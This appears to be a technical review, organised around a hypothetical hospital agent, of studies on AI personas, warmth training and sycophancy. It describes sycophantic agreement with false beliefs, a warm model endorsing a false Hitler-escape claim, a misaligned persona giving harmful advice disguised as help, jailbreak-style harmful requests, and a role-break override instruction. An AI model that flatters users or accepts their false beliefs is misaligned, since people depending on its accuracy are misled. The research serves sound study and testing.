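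Low agreeableness improved the group's accuracy only when the agent that received it was usually right. In the weak agents, it made the group less accurate. Giving the strong agent more influence did not always help either. When only the strong agent had a prompt, which made it disagreeable, its influence was 68.4% and the group's accuracy was 68.1%. When the weak agents were also prompted to be agreeable, the strong agent's influence rose to 71.4% but accuracy fell to 67.2%, apparently because some of the weak agents' objections were useful. A hospital should therefore find out how often Maren is right when a doctor objects before making her disagreeable.

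The extraversion results suggest that the experiment needed a control with a neutral personality prompt, since the baseline had no personality text. Prompting either side to be outgoing or reserved reduced that side's influence by 3 to 4 points. Perhaps any personality prompt makes an agent slightly easier to sway. If so, high agreeableness had no effect of its own on the weak agents, and low agreeableness helped the strong agent by more than 9.6 points.

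### Changed judgement or obedience

Low agreeableness made agents more resistant to persuasion in experiments by Shah, Liu and Xu, though not with every model. The evidence on openness is harder to combine because Bilgin and colleagues used the word to mean readiness to change one's stance, while Liu and colleagues used it to mean being imaginative and holding liberal views. Extraversion has no consistent effect. Liu and colleagues' introverted agents tended to keep their answers even though their prompt called them submissive, while Xu and colleagues' reserved agents lost influence.

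As well as naming a trait, the prompts in *When Order Matters* told the disagreeable agent to "resist updating your answer unless strong counter-evidence is provided" and the agreeable one to favour compromise. To see how much these instructions mattered, Xu and colleagues also tested a prompt that only told the agent to assume high or low agreeableness. They used it with one pairing, GPT-4o-mini as the weak model and Gemini 3 Flash as the strong one.

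When the prompt gave only the trait's name, the strong agent had 4.2 points more influence if it was disagreeable than if it was agreeable. With the full instructions, the gap for the same pairing was 18.3 points on one of the four sets of questions and 21.0 on another. Giving only the name also did not improve accuracy, which was 74.2% with a disagreeable strong agent and 74.4% without a personality prompt. On this evidence, most of the effect came from telling the agent how to respond to disagreement.

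Like the procedure in Maren's role, that instruction specifies what should change the agent's mind. Xu and colleagues did not report the strong agent's capitulation and correction rates, so it isn't clear whether the agent judged the counter-evidence or refused to change its answer. Refusing would also have raised accuracy, because the strong agent was usually right.

#### Evidence from internal activity

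Similar answers can come from different internal states. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) prompted Gemma 2 with three personas that agree with people for different reasons: warmth, a desire for approval or fear of conflict. A judge model reading the answers identified the persona only 57.8% of the time, while a linear probe of Gemma's activations was always right. The probe may have partly detected the wording of the three prompts. It was still right 96.7% of the time when only the situation suggested the reason for agreeing, but those situations also differed in wording. Removing the activation patterns that distinguished the personas hardly changed the model's next-word predictions, so those patterns probably weren't essential to its agreement.

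*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) compared the directions for sycophancy and for personality traits in the internal activity of several small models. Sycophancy was most similar to extraversion, not agreeableness, and had little or no relation to openness. The results are preliminary, and similarity does not show that one trait causes the other, but they suggest that lowering agreeableness may not remove sycophancy.

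Neither experiment shows whether a persona changes what the model treats as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found that prompted personas mostly did not change this, which is better explained by the models obeying the prompt than by a change in their judgement.

### What prompted traits leave unknown about trained ones

All the personality effects on persuasion described here come from prompting. Bilgin and colleagues trained some small models, but only to predict how an agent would update its beliefs. The closest evidence on training comes from models fine-tuned on low-agreeableness text and models fine-tuned to give warmer answers.

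A prompted Maren has the rule for changing her mind in her prompt at every turn, but a trained Maren would have to learn it from examples. If most of those examples showed her rejecting objections, she might learn to reject all of them, even those backed by good evidence. The prompted experiments can't show how likely this is, because their agents never had to infer the rule.

They also can't show how a trained trait would interact with later instructions. In the belief-box experiment, an instruction to defend a belief conflicted with one to accept opposing arguments. If a doctor tells Maren to be more open-minded, a trait trained into the weights might persist, or that one sentence might override it. Most of Shah and colleagues' personas agreed with users less than a generic assistant did. It's unclear whether a trained persona would too, because training could also change how the model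 responds under the generic prompt.

Questionnaire scores would not settle these questions. Llama 3.3's self-ratings for open-mindedness were higher than Phi-4's at every level, but Phi-4 changed its stance more often at the two highest levels.

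## Choosing a warm or neutral conversational style

A warmer Maren should still give the same warnings about doses. The main experiments on warmth trained the style into the models' weights, unlike most research on roles and personality traits. The trained models gave more wrong answers and became somewhat more likely to accept a user's false belief. Researchers disagree about how much of this decline comes from warmth and how much any further training on the same conversations would cause.

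### Five models trained to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, started with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies to sound like the user's closest and most supportive friend. They instructed it to validate feelings, offer reassurance and say "we", while leaving every fact unchanged. They compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals to check that it had done so.

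They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on the warm replies: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. To confirm that the models became warmer, they used a score called SocioT Warmth. It relies on GPT-2, a small older model, to estimate how likely a reply is after a phrase such as "My friend said" and after one such as "The stranger said":

$W = \ln P(\text{reply} \mid \text{warm phrase}) - \ln P(\text{reply} \mid \text{cold phrase})$

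A higher $W$ means the reply reads more like something a friend would say. The scores rose fastest during the first two passes through the training data, so the researchers tested each model after two passes.

The tests covered trivia, common misconceptions, medical exam questions and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warm training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that controlled for differences between models and tests. When the researchers asked whether Hitler died in Berlin in 1945 or escaped to Argentina, the warm Mistral Small replied that many people believe he escaped, and cited declassified documents as support.

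The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no clear difference.

#### The effect of a false belief

For a study of persuasion, the most relevant test is one in which the user states a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Warm models made 11.0 points more errors than the originals on such questions. But they also made 7.6 points more errors when the user stated no belief, in an analysis that included emotional and other added contexts. With $E$ as the error rate, the extra influence of the false belief is

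$(E_{\text{warm}} - E_{\text{original}})_{\text{false belief}} - (E_{\text{warm}} - E_{\text{original}})_{\text{no belief}} = 11.0 - 7.6 = 3.4 \text{ points}$

So less than a third of the additional errors came from greater susceptibility to the user's belief. The rest came from warm models being less accurate in general. The following table gives the same calculation for each model, averaged over nine contexts (eight for GPT-4o).

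| Model | Added errors, no stated belief | Added errors, false belief | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.2 points | 7.3 points | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 points | 7.0 points | 1.3 |
| Mistral Small | 11.7 points | 13.6 points | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 10.8 points | 17.2 points | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 3.0 points | 6.8 points | 3.8 |

The effect had the same direction on all five models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The user stated the belief in the first message, so the model had no earlier answer to abandon, and the effect is therefore not a capitulation rate. The users' beliefs were also always false, so the results don't show whether a warm model would follow correct suggestions more readily too. If it would, warmth made the model easier to influence in general.

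#### The range of 10 to 30 points

The abstract gives a much larger figure, an increase in errors of 10 to 30 points, which describes the worst conditions rather than the average. The researchers tested each model in 18 conditions, made up of the nine contexts with and without a false belief. Averaged over the four tests, the increase ranged from 0.25 points, for Llama 8B with no added context, to 27.5 points, for Qwen when a sad user stated a false belief. Only about a third of the conditions reached 10 points, and nearly all of those came from Mistral Small and Qwen. GPT-4o's increases were mostly between 2 and 8 points.

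*Nature* published the study in April 2026 under a more cautious title, which replaced "makes them less reliable" with "can reduce accuracy", according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026). Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner's (2026) summary for the Oxford Internet Institute describes warm chatbots as up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate false beliefs. The 40% is a relative increase over the original models, which already got roughly a quarter of their answers wrong when the user stated a false belief.

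#### Cold training and warm prompts

Ibrahim and colleagues checked in several ways whether warmth itself caused the errors. Training hardly changed the models' scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but errors still increased by 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

In the most informative check, the researchers trained Qwen 32B and Llama 70B on the same conversations in a cold style. GPT-4o had rewritten the warm replies to be direct, concise and unemotional. The researchers also tested the original versions of both models with a system prompt instruction to be warm. The table shows the change in accuracy from the original model, in percentage points, averaged over the nine contexts.

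| Version | Llama 70B: no belief | Llama 70B: false belief | Qwen 32B: no belief | Qwen 32B: false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained warm | −5.7 | −7.0 | −10.8 | −17.2 |
| Trained cold | +5.6 | +6.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Prompted warm | +2.3 | −0.3 | −3.2 | −9.5 |

Cold training did little or no harm to either model, so the conversations alone can't explain the loss of accuracy unless the concise style happened to offset their effect.

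A warm prompt reduced Qwen's accuracy much less than warm training did, and it made Llama slightly more accurate when the user stated no belief. But a user's false belief had about the same extra influence on Qwen with a warm prompt (6.3 points) as after warm training (6.4 points), and it had more on Llama with the prompt (2.7 points) than after training (1.3 points). In these two models, training caused most of the general loss of accuracy, but a warm prompt was enough to make them more susceptible to false beliefs. Developers therefore can't avoid that susceptibility just by prompting for warmth instead of training for it.

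### Training on the same conversations without changing the tone

A cold rewrite still changes the tone, so it can't show what happens when a model trains on the original replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, using a larger collection of 15,870 conversations from the same source. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on three versions of the collection. The first kept the original replies, and the second made every reply warm. In the third, the tone depended on the request: direct for facts, mathematics and code, firm for mistaken or doubtful claims, professional for medicine and other high-stakes subjects, and warm for emotional topics.

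The table gives the change in score from the original model, in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

| Test | Original replies | Warm replies | Varied tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| Trivia | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| Medical exam questions | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |
| School mathematics | −13.3 | −8.0 | −6.0 |

The first three tests draw on question sets that Ibrahim and colleagues also used. On these tests, training on the original replies lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points, and training on warm replies lowered them by 5.9. Both drops are close to the 7.43 points that Ibrahim and colleagues attributed to warmth. Across all 11 tests and three models, the warm version did at least as well as the version trained on the original replies in 22 of 33 comparisons, though Llama's warm version did worse on six of the 11 tests.

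Shi and colleagues conclude that the lower test scores come mainly from a mismatch between the training data and the tests. The training data consisted of long, casual conversations, while most of the tests used single questions with one right answer. Training on such conversations would make a model worse at these tests whatever their tone.

#### Data that matches the tasks

To test this explanation, they built a smaller set of 4,803 examples covering mathematics, logic, law, medicine, safety, emotional support and resistance to sycophancy. GPT-4o wrote two replies to each, one always warm and one in a tone that suited the task. Warm training on this set lowered scores on misconceptions, trivia and medical questions by an average of only 0.6 points. Practice on similar questions could explain the medical result, because the set included examples from the same source as the medical test,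 but none from the sources of the other two tests.

This supports the mismatch explanation but doesn't settle it, because the smaller set meant less than a third as much training, which would itself reduce the damage. Shi and colleagues did not train a model on 4,803 of the casual conversations to separate the two causes.

#### Honesty under pressure

Warm training on the matched set still lowered scores on MASK, a test of honesty. MASK elicits a model's belief, then presses the model to assert the opposite, for example by requesting an article that proves the moon landing was a hoax. The score is the share of cases in which the model does not contradict its belief.

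| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50% | 31% | 68% |
| Casual conversations, original replies | 34% | 63% | 42% |
| Casual conversations, warm | 42% | 65% | 57% |
| Casual conversations, varied tone | 70% | 68% | 72% |
| Matched tasks, warm | 27% | 22% | 55% |
| Matched tasks, varied tone | 42% | 51% | 62% |

After warm training on the matched set, honesty fell by 23, 9 and 13 points. It isn't clear that warmth was the cause, because there was no version of that set in a neutral tone. But on the casual conversations, the warm models were more honest than those trained on the original replies. Varying the tone produced more honest models than uniform warmth in all six comparisons, by 3 to 29 points. The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

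Llama also became slightly less sycophantic after training on matched tasks with varied tone, siding with the user's stated opinion in 90.4% of cases, compared with 96.3% for the original model. Tone may have little to do with this drop, because a firm reply to a mistaken user usually contains a correction, and the model could have learned from that content. On the casual conversations, all three models trained with varied tone scored lower for empathy than the originals, even on questions from people seeking counselling.

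### Comparing the two experiments

The two experiments are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because they differ in several ways that affect the result.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,617, two passes | 15,870, one pass |
| Models | Five, from 8B to GPT-4o | Three, all 8B |
| Control for training | Cold rewrite, on the 32B and 70B models | Original replies, on all three models |
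| Test of sycophancy | False beliefs about facts | Opinions with no right answer |

Shi and colleagues ran about five times as many conversations through each model as Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained their open models at half the learning rate. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights. Heavier training on unrelated material gives a model more opportunity to lose existing skills, and small models may lose them more easily. In the earlier experiment, only the 8-billion-parameter Llama showed a clear drop in general knowledge. A mismatch could therefore account for most of the damage in three small, heavily trained models but little of it in two larger, lightly trained ones.

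Neither control isolates tone completely. The cold replies were more concise as well as less friendly, and the concision may have improved the answers. In the later experiment, a model rewrote the warm replies but not the original ones, so rewriting may have improved or damaged the warm replies in ways unrelated to tone. A better control would have the same model rewrite every reply in a plain tone.

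The test format also affects scores. The original Llama 8B solved 77.1% of school mathematics problems in the first experiment, where it could reason before answering, and 39% in the second, where it had to give only a number in a fixed format. Some of the losses in the second experiment could have occurred because training on casual conversations made the models worse at answering in that format.

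The prompting experiments also count against the claim that warmth is harmless. Shi and colleagues gave the original Llama 8B the warm prompt from the earlier study. Its score on misconceptions fell from 74.3% to 57.9%, on medical exam questions from 55.0% to 42.6%, and on a test of medical reasoning from 43.4% to 21.7%. A mismatch in training data can't explain these losses, because the model had no further training. But the same prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores on the first two tests by only 1.1 and 2.4 points and slightly raised its score on the third.

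The experiments disagree about whether users' emotions harm warm models more than the original models. Shi and colleagues added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to questions for Llama and DeepSeek. On medical reasoning, the original models lost 14 and 6 points, while the versions trained to be warm on matched tasks lost 4 and 5. These results show no sign of the greater harm to warm models found earlier for sadness. Training on matched tasks may have protected them.

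The later experiment didn't test the finding about false beliefs, because its sycophancy questions covered philosophy, politics and research, where agreeing with the user isn't a factual error. The original models also agreed with the user more than 93% of the time, which left little room for warmth to increase agreement. The evidence suggests that the 7.43-point increase overstates the effect of warmth, at least for small models, but that warmth can still make a model more willing to accept a false belief. Nobody has yet tested that effect against a control trained on the same conversations in a neutral tone.

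### Warm replies to sceptical users

In ordinary conversations, warm replies mostly go to friendly users who get what they asked for. A model trained on these conversations could learn that being warm means complying. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried to prevent this by making the users in the training data less agreeable. They had GPT-4o rewrite the users' messages to be sceptical, blunt and resistant to social pressure, then write replies that stayed warm and calm. The prompted experiments on agreeableness instead assigned low agreeableness to the agent.

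The researchers trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 3,000 of these conversations and compared them with models trained on ordinary warm rewrites. They tested whether the models would comply with harmful requests, such as requests for torture instructions. When the training conversations involved sceptical users, all four models complied with direct requests less often than their ordinary warm counterparts. On a second set of requests, which included tricks to get around a refusal, three models improved and Qwen2.5 7B got worse, although the paper's text describes an improvement in all four. When the training conversations were about mental health, all four models improved on both sets.

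Rewriting only the users' messages made three of the four models safer against direct requests than rewriting both sides. But it removed most of the benefit of warm training, as warmth scores fell below the original level on two models and rose only slightly on Llama. The calm, warm replies restored the warmth.

Cheung and Yang's choice of trait was partly circular. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on data for the high and low ends of each Big Five trait, chose low agreeableness because it gave the best result on a test of harmful requests, and then used the same model and test in the main experiments. They acknowledge this and point to the other three models as better evidence. But in the main comparison, the improvement on direct requests was statistically clear only for Llama after they corrected for testing four models.

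The scoring could also make the models look safer than they are. A program counted a reply as safe if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so an apologetic style may have led it to count more replies as safe. In one published conversation, the model gave nearly the same general description of a hacking tool to five different questions. It avoided the harmful request at the end but also failed to answer the harmless questions before it. General knowledge scores fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points across the four models.

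Cheung and Yang did not test sycophancy or false beliefs. A model that refuses to explain torture may still agree that a dangerous dose is fine. Their data does include examples that would be useful for Maren, in which the agent stays kind to someone who is annoyed with her. To reduce capitulation, the examples would also need to show her standing by a correct warning while staying kind.

### Grading instructions that reward agreement

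Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy warm replies. In reinforcement learning, the developer influences the model through the grader's instructions, which can unintentionally reward agreement.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but some of the instructions defined the value as agreeing with the user. For supportiveness, the best replies to a user "validate their views". For social harmony, the best replies avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

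For each value, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B with these instructions and another with instructions that favoured the opposite. They then tested all the copies on messages containing claims they had already labelled, for example as invalid or contested. A reply counted as inappropriate agreement if it endorsed, or failed to challenge, a claim that called for correction.

After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for their opposites and 37.9% for a model trained with neutral instructions. For all 20 values, the copy trained to favour the value agreed inappropriately more often than its opposite, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 percentage points. The average gap grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000, so longer training might have widened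 it further.

This experiment shows a possible cause of sycophancy, but not how common the problem is. The researchers screened 3,602 values to find ones likely to make a judge prefer sycophantic replies. When they repeated the training with 20 values chosen at random, sycophancy rose in some cases and fell in others. They also used only one small model.

Shi and colleagues report a similar trade-off from a single run on Qwen2.5 7B, in which the grader mainly rewarded empathy. The model's score for counselling replies rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its trivia and honesty scores each fell by about 6 points. The grading instructions mentioned accuracy, but the grader had no correct answers to check the replies against.

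Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined two other possible sources of agreement, human preference data and information about the user. In three preference datasets, people chose the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often when agreement was appropriate. Information about the user had a larger effect. Across 14 models with no further training, a one-paragraph profile of the user placed directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points. A warm agent that remembers its users could therefore have two sources of agreement, its warmth and its memory, and a developer should test it with memory switched on.

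### Building and testing a warm agent

Before training, a developer can try a prompt that asks for warmth but puts accuracy first. When Shi and colleagues gave Llama 8B such a prompt, its honesty score rose from 50.4% under a minimal prompt to 84.8%, and its empathy score rose slightly. The model still agreed with the user's opinion in 77% of cases. The tuned prompt in *FIGS* also kept most of an assistant's warmth while reducing sycophancy. If a prompt passes the tests, the developer can avoid the loss of skills that comes with training.

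If the hospital does decide to train a warmer Maren, the conversations should resemble her work, with doctors asking about real prescriptions. Some of the doctors should be rude or sceptical. The examples should separate kindness from agreement, so that she is equally warm in both of these replies:

- "I know this is the last thing you need at the end of a night shift. The dose is still too high for her kidney function, so I'm keeping the warning."
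- "Thank you for sending the new blood test. Her kidney function is normal, so I'm withdrawing the warning."

The tone can also vary within a conversation. Maren might acknowledge a doctor's frustration in one sentence and then state the dose plainly.

A person should check the facts in a sample of the rewritten replies. Cheung and Yang checked 100 of their own and judged that 95% had preserved the content. At that rate, a set of 3,000 would contain about 150 altered examples, and a model could learn errors from them that might be mistaken for an effect of warmth. If the hospital uses reinforcement learning, it should check the grading instructions for any line that rewards validating the user's views or penalises corrections. The grader should also have the correct verdict for each prescription.

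To find the cause of any change, the developer needs several versions of the model, trained for the same number of steps on the same conversations.

| Version | What a comparison with the warm version shows |
|---|---|
| Original model, no prompt for warmth | The total effect of warm training |
| Trained on the replies before rewriting | The effect of rewriting and tone together |
| Trained on a plain rewrite by the same model | The effect of tone |
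| Trained with tone varied by situation | The cost of being warm everywhere |
| Original model with a warm prompt | The effect of training rather than prompting |

If the budget allows only one trained control, the plain rewrite is the most useful because it differs from the warm version only in tone.

Each version should answer the same questions with no stated belief, with a false belief and with a true one. None of these experiments included true beliefs, which would show whether warmth also makes the agent more willing to accept a correction. The developer should then measure capitulation and correction over several messages. These conversations should include some users who are upset and others who signal that they don't want to hear disagreement. The latter matter because the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately with such users in 34.2% of cases,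 compared with 14.0% for users who were open to disagreement.

Detecting an extra 3.4-point effect from a false belief takes roughly 5,000 independent trials for each combination of version and belief when the error rate is about 25%.

If the warm version and the plain rewrite lose the same amount of accuracy, the conversations or the amount of training caused the loss, and making Maren colder would not help. If only the warm version follows false beliefs more often, the developer should add more examples in which she is kind and still disagrees. If the warm version also accepts more true corrections, the choice between warm and neutral depends on how often the hospital's doctors are right.

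## Training the persona into the model

Once the hospital has decided who Maren is, a system prompt is the sensible first way to make a model behave like her, because it costs almost nothing and the hospital can correct a mistake within minutes. Training takes data, computing time and a new round of tests after every change, so the hospital needs a reason to choose it. For example, the prompted Maren might slip back into the default persona during long conversations, or the model might fail to show a trait however the prompt describes it.

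Steering with a persona vector usually takes fewer resources than training. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) used 2,000 answers for each personality trait, and the operator can adjust the trait's strength without retraining. But steering can weaken a model's safety training. When *PERSONA* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B on harmful requests, 25.3% succeeded without steering. Steering towards self-interest, which it largely failed to induce, raised that rate by only 0.6 percentage points. Traits that were easier to induce, and that safety training had not targeted, measurably reduced safety.

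Access may settle the question. Some companies let customers fine-tune a rented model but not steer it.

### Open Character Training

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a complete method for training a character in *Open Character Training*, along with code, data and trained models. The method starts from a written description of the character, rather than from existing replies rewritten to sound warmer. They trained 11 personas into each of three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Nine of the personas were sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic and loving. A "flourishing" persona told hard truths and put humanity's welfare first, and a "misaligned" one gave harmful advice disguised as help.

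#### The written description

Each description, which the researchers call a constitution, consists of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's constitution includes a willingness to tease people gently and to joke about its own mistakes. The researchers revised the wording after testing early models. A statement for Maren might read: "I stand by a correct warning when a doctor is annoyed with me, and I withdraw a warning when new evidence shows that the dose is safe."

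#### The preference data

A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, is given the constitution and answers a set of messages in character. The model in training answers the same messages without the constitution. Each pair of answers becomes one training example, with the larger model's answer marked as better. Some messages come from a general collection, and others are specific to the persona. For the persona-specific messages, the researchers wrote several for each statement in the constitution, and Llama 3.3 70B generated many more like them.

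The training method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model to reduce

$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\dfrac{\pi(y^{+})}{\pi_0(y^{+})} - \ln\dfrac{\pi(y^{-})}{\pi_0(y^{-})}\right]\right)$

Here $y^{+}$ is the better answer and $y^{-}$ the worse one, $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer during training, $\pi_0$ is the probability it assigned before training, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss $L$ falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. To save computing time, the researchers used a technique called LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged.

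All the better answers come from GLM 4.5 Air and all the worse ones from another model, so the trained model may pick up habits of GLM 4.5 Air that have nothing to do with the persona. A same-data control for Maren would use answers GLM 4.5 Air gave without the constitution as the better ones.

#### The model's reflections on itself

In the last stage, the partly trained model writes about its own character. It answers ten prompts, such as a request for a long encyclopaedia-style biography of itself, 1,000 times each. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts then reinforces the character and adds details the constitution left out. The nonchalant Llama model, for instance, expanded its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

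That invention is harmless, but a model could also write that Maren never backs down. The hospital should read a sample of the reflections before training on them, because the model will learn whatever they contain.

#### A test of revealed preferences

A model's description of its own personality often doesn't match its behaviour, so Maiya and colleagues had each model choose between traits. They gave it two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt whichever it preferred without naming its choice. A judge model then inferred the choice from the answer. The researchers used 25,000 answers to calculate Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. A trait that scores 100 points above another should be chosen over it about 64% of the time.

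Training raised the scores of traits in the constitution and lowered those of opposing traits that the constitution did not mention. The loving and flourishing personas both became less arrogant, but sycophancy fell more in the flourishing one. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. Some of that convergence could come from their shared teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, which was also the judge and may have recognised its own way of expressing a trait.

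#### Attempts to break the character

To test whether the personas lasted, the researchers added instructions such as "Ignore any notions of role-play" to 500 messages. A classifier then tried to identify the persona from each answer. Models given a persona only in a system prompt often reverted to the default assistant. Steered personas lasted much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. On average, the classifier recognised the trained personas most easily.

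In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply, and a trained version continued after the user said "Tell me more." The table shows the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every persona correctly, and how often a judge found the fully trained model's answers more coherent than those from other methods.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 after preference training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
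| F1 after both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than a prompted persona | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than a steered persona | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

The reflections helped the personas persist after an out-of-character reply. This would be useful for Maren if she joined a conversation another agent had started.

These tests measured whether models stayed in character, which is different from resisting persuasion. Nobody argued with the models about a fact, and a sycophantic persona scored well by remaining sycophantic. What counts as obeying the instruction to drop the role also depends on whether the persona came from a prompt or from training. A model that was only prompted to be Maren obeys by reverting to the assistant, but a model trained to be Maren by default may be obeying when it answers in her voice.

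The researchers conclude that training left general ability intact, except in the misaligned persona, whose constitution calls for misleading answers. Their results mostly support this, but Qwen's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and 47.4% with the loving one, drops several times the standard error. Llama's score fell by 3.0 points with the flourishing persona and 0.5 with the loving one, and Gemma's rose slightly. Warmth is an unlikely cause, since Qwen's score fell about as much with the flourishing persona, which is built to tell hard truths, as with the loving one.

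### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Open Character Training makes a persona stronger. For a medication reviewer, the hospital might also want the opposite effect on part of her behaviour, so that her verdict on a dose stays the same whether her prompt calls her meticulous or cheerful. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, studied this using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. They measured a model's sensitivity to personas with

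$\text{stability} = \dfrac{\text{accuracy under the worst persona}}{\text{accuracy under the best persona}}$

They first compared public models on mathematics under 16 prompted personas, from experts to a young child. Qwen3 models, whose development relied on RLVR, were more stable across these personas than Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. When Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Qwen3 32B both answered as a kindergartener, a judge found the Llama model more childlike in 50.2% of comparisons and less childlike in 33.0%. These model families differ in many other ways, so the comparison only suggests that RLVR makes models steadier and worse at role-play.

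#### Why accuracy becomes less dependent on the persona

The researchers' mathematical explanation treats a persona as a shift in the model's style of answering. Suppose the original model is right with probability $\mu$ under some persona. Training rewards right answers but penalises departures from the original model, with a strength $\beta$. If training includes the persona and reaches the best possible balance, accuracy becomes

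$\alpha = \dfrac{k\mu}{k\mu + 1 - \mu}, \qquad k = e^{1/\beta}$

In a hypothetical example, $k$ is 10 and the original model is right 30% of the time as a child and 60% as an expert. Training raises these figures to 81% and 94%, so stability rises from 0.50 to 0.86. The weaker persona gains more because it has more room to improve.

The same calculation explains why training weakens role-play. Training multiplies the probability of each style by $1 + (k-1)\mu_s$, where $\mu_s$ is how often that style leads to a right answer. With $k = 10$, a style that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 9.1, and one that is right 20% of the time gets 2.8. If talking like a child tends to produce wrong answers, training makes the model talk that way less often. The derivation assumes that style and reasoning are separate, which is only roughly true of a real model.

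#### Mixing personas into the training

PerMix-RLVR, a method from Oh and colleagues, places a randomly chosen persona in the system prompt of every training problem and still rewards only the answer. They compared it with other methods on Llama 3.1 8B and trained every version on school mathematics. The table gives results on harder mathematics problems, under personas not used in training, and on a role-play test called PersonaGym.

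| Training | Accuracy, worst persona | Accuracy, best persona | Stability | Role-play consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| Supervised, no personas | 30.3% | 37.2% | 0.805 | 2.53 |
| Supervised, personas in the prompt | 33.0% | 35.3% | 0.880 | 2.88 |
| Supervised, personas in prompt and answers | 24.8% | 41.2% | 0.591 | 3.31 |
| RLVR | 34.0% | 49.6% | 0.675 | 3.06 |
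| PerMix-RLVR | 41.0% | 48.6% | 0.818 | 3.41 |

Ordinary RLVR slightly reduced role-play consistency, but mixing personas into the training prompts raised it above its original level. The penalty for departing from the original model plausibly explains the increase. When the prompt contains a persona, the original model answers in character, so the penalty discourages the trained model from dropping the character.

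The stability score can mislead by itself, because the model with the highest score in the table did almost equally badly under every persona. PerMix-RLVR's more useful result is that it raised accuracy under the worst persona from 28.6% to 41.0%.

The hospital could use this method if it has past prescriptions with known verdicts. Maren's personality would still come from the prompt. Nobody tested whether the method makes a model harder to mislead with a false argument.

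### Training the style and prompting the traits

A developer can also put part of a persona in the prompt and train the rest into the weights. Kruijssen and Emmons (2025), in *Deterministic AI Agent Personality Expression through Standard Psychological Diagnostics*, gave ten agents different Big Five profiles in their system prompts. The agents then took personality questionnaires, some on ordinary GPT-4o and some on a version fine-tuned on 130 examples of a terse, cryptic style.

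Fine-tuning barely changed how closely the agents' questionnaire answers matched their assigned profiles. The average of 16 accuracy measures fell from 0.78 to 0.76, and it was 0.72 for both the ordinary and fine-tuned models when the agents had to explain their answers. The style of the answers changed a great deal. When asked whether it was the life of the party, one agent said on the ordinary model that it preferred "observing details and dynamics from a calm corner", and on the fine-tuned model that "the party is noise".

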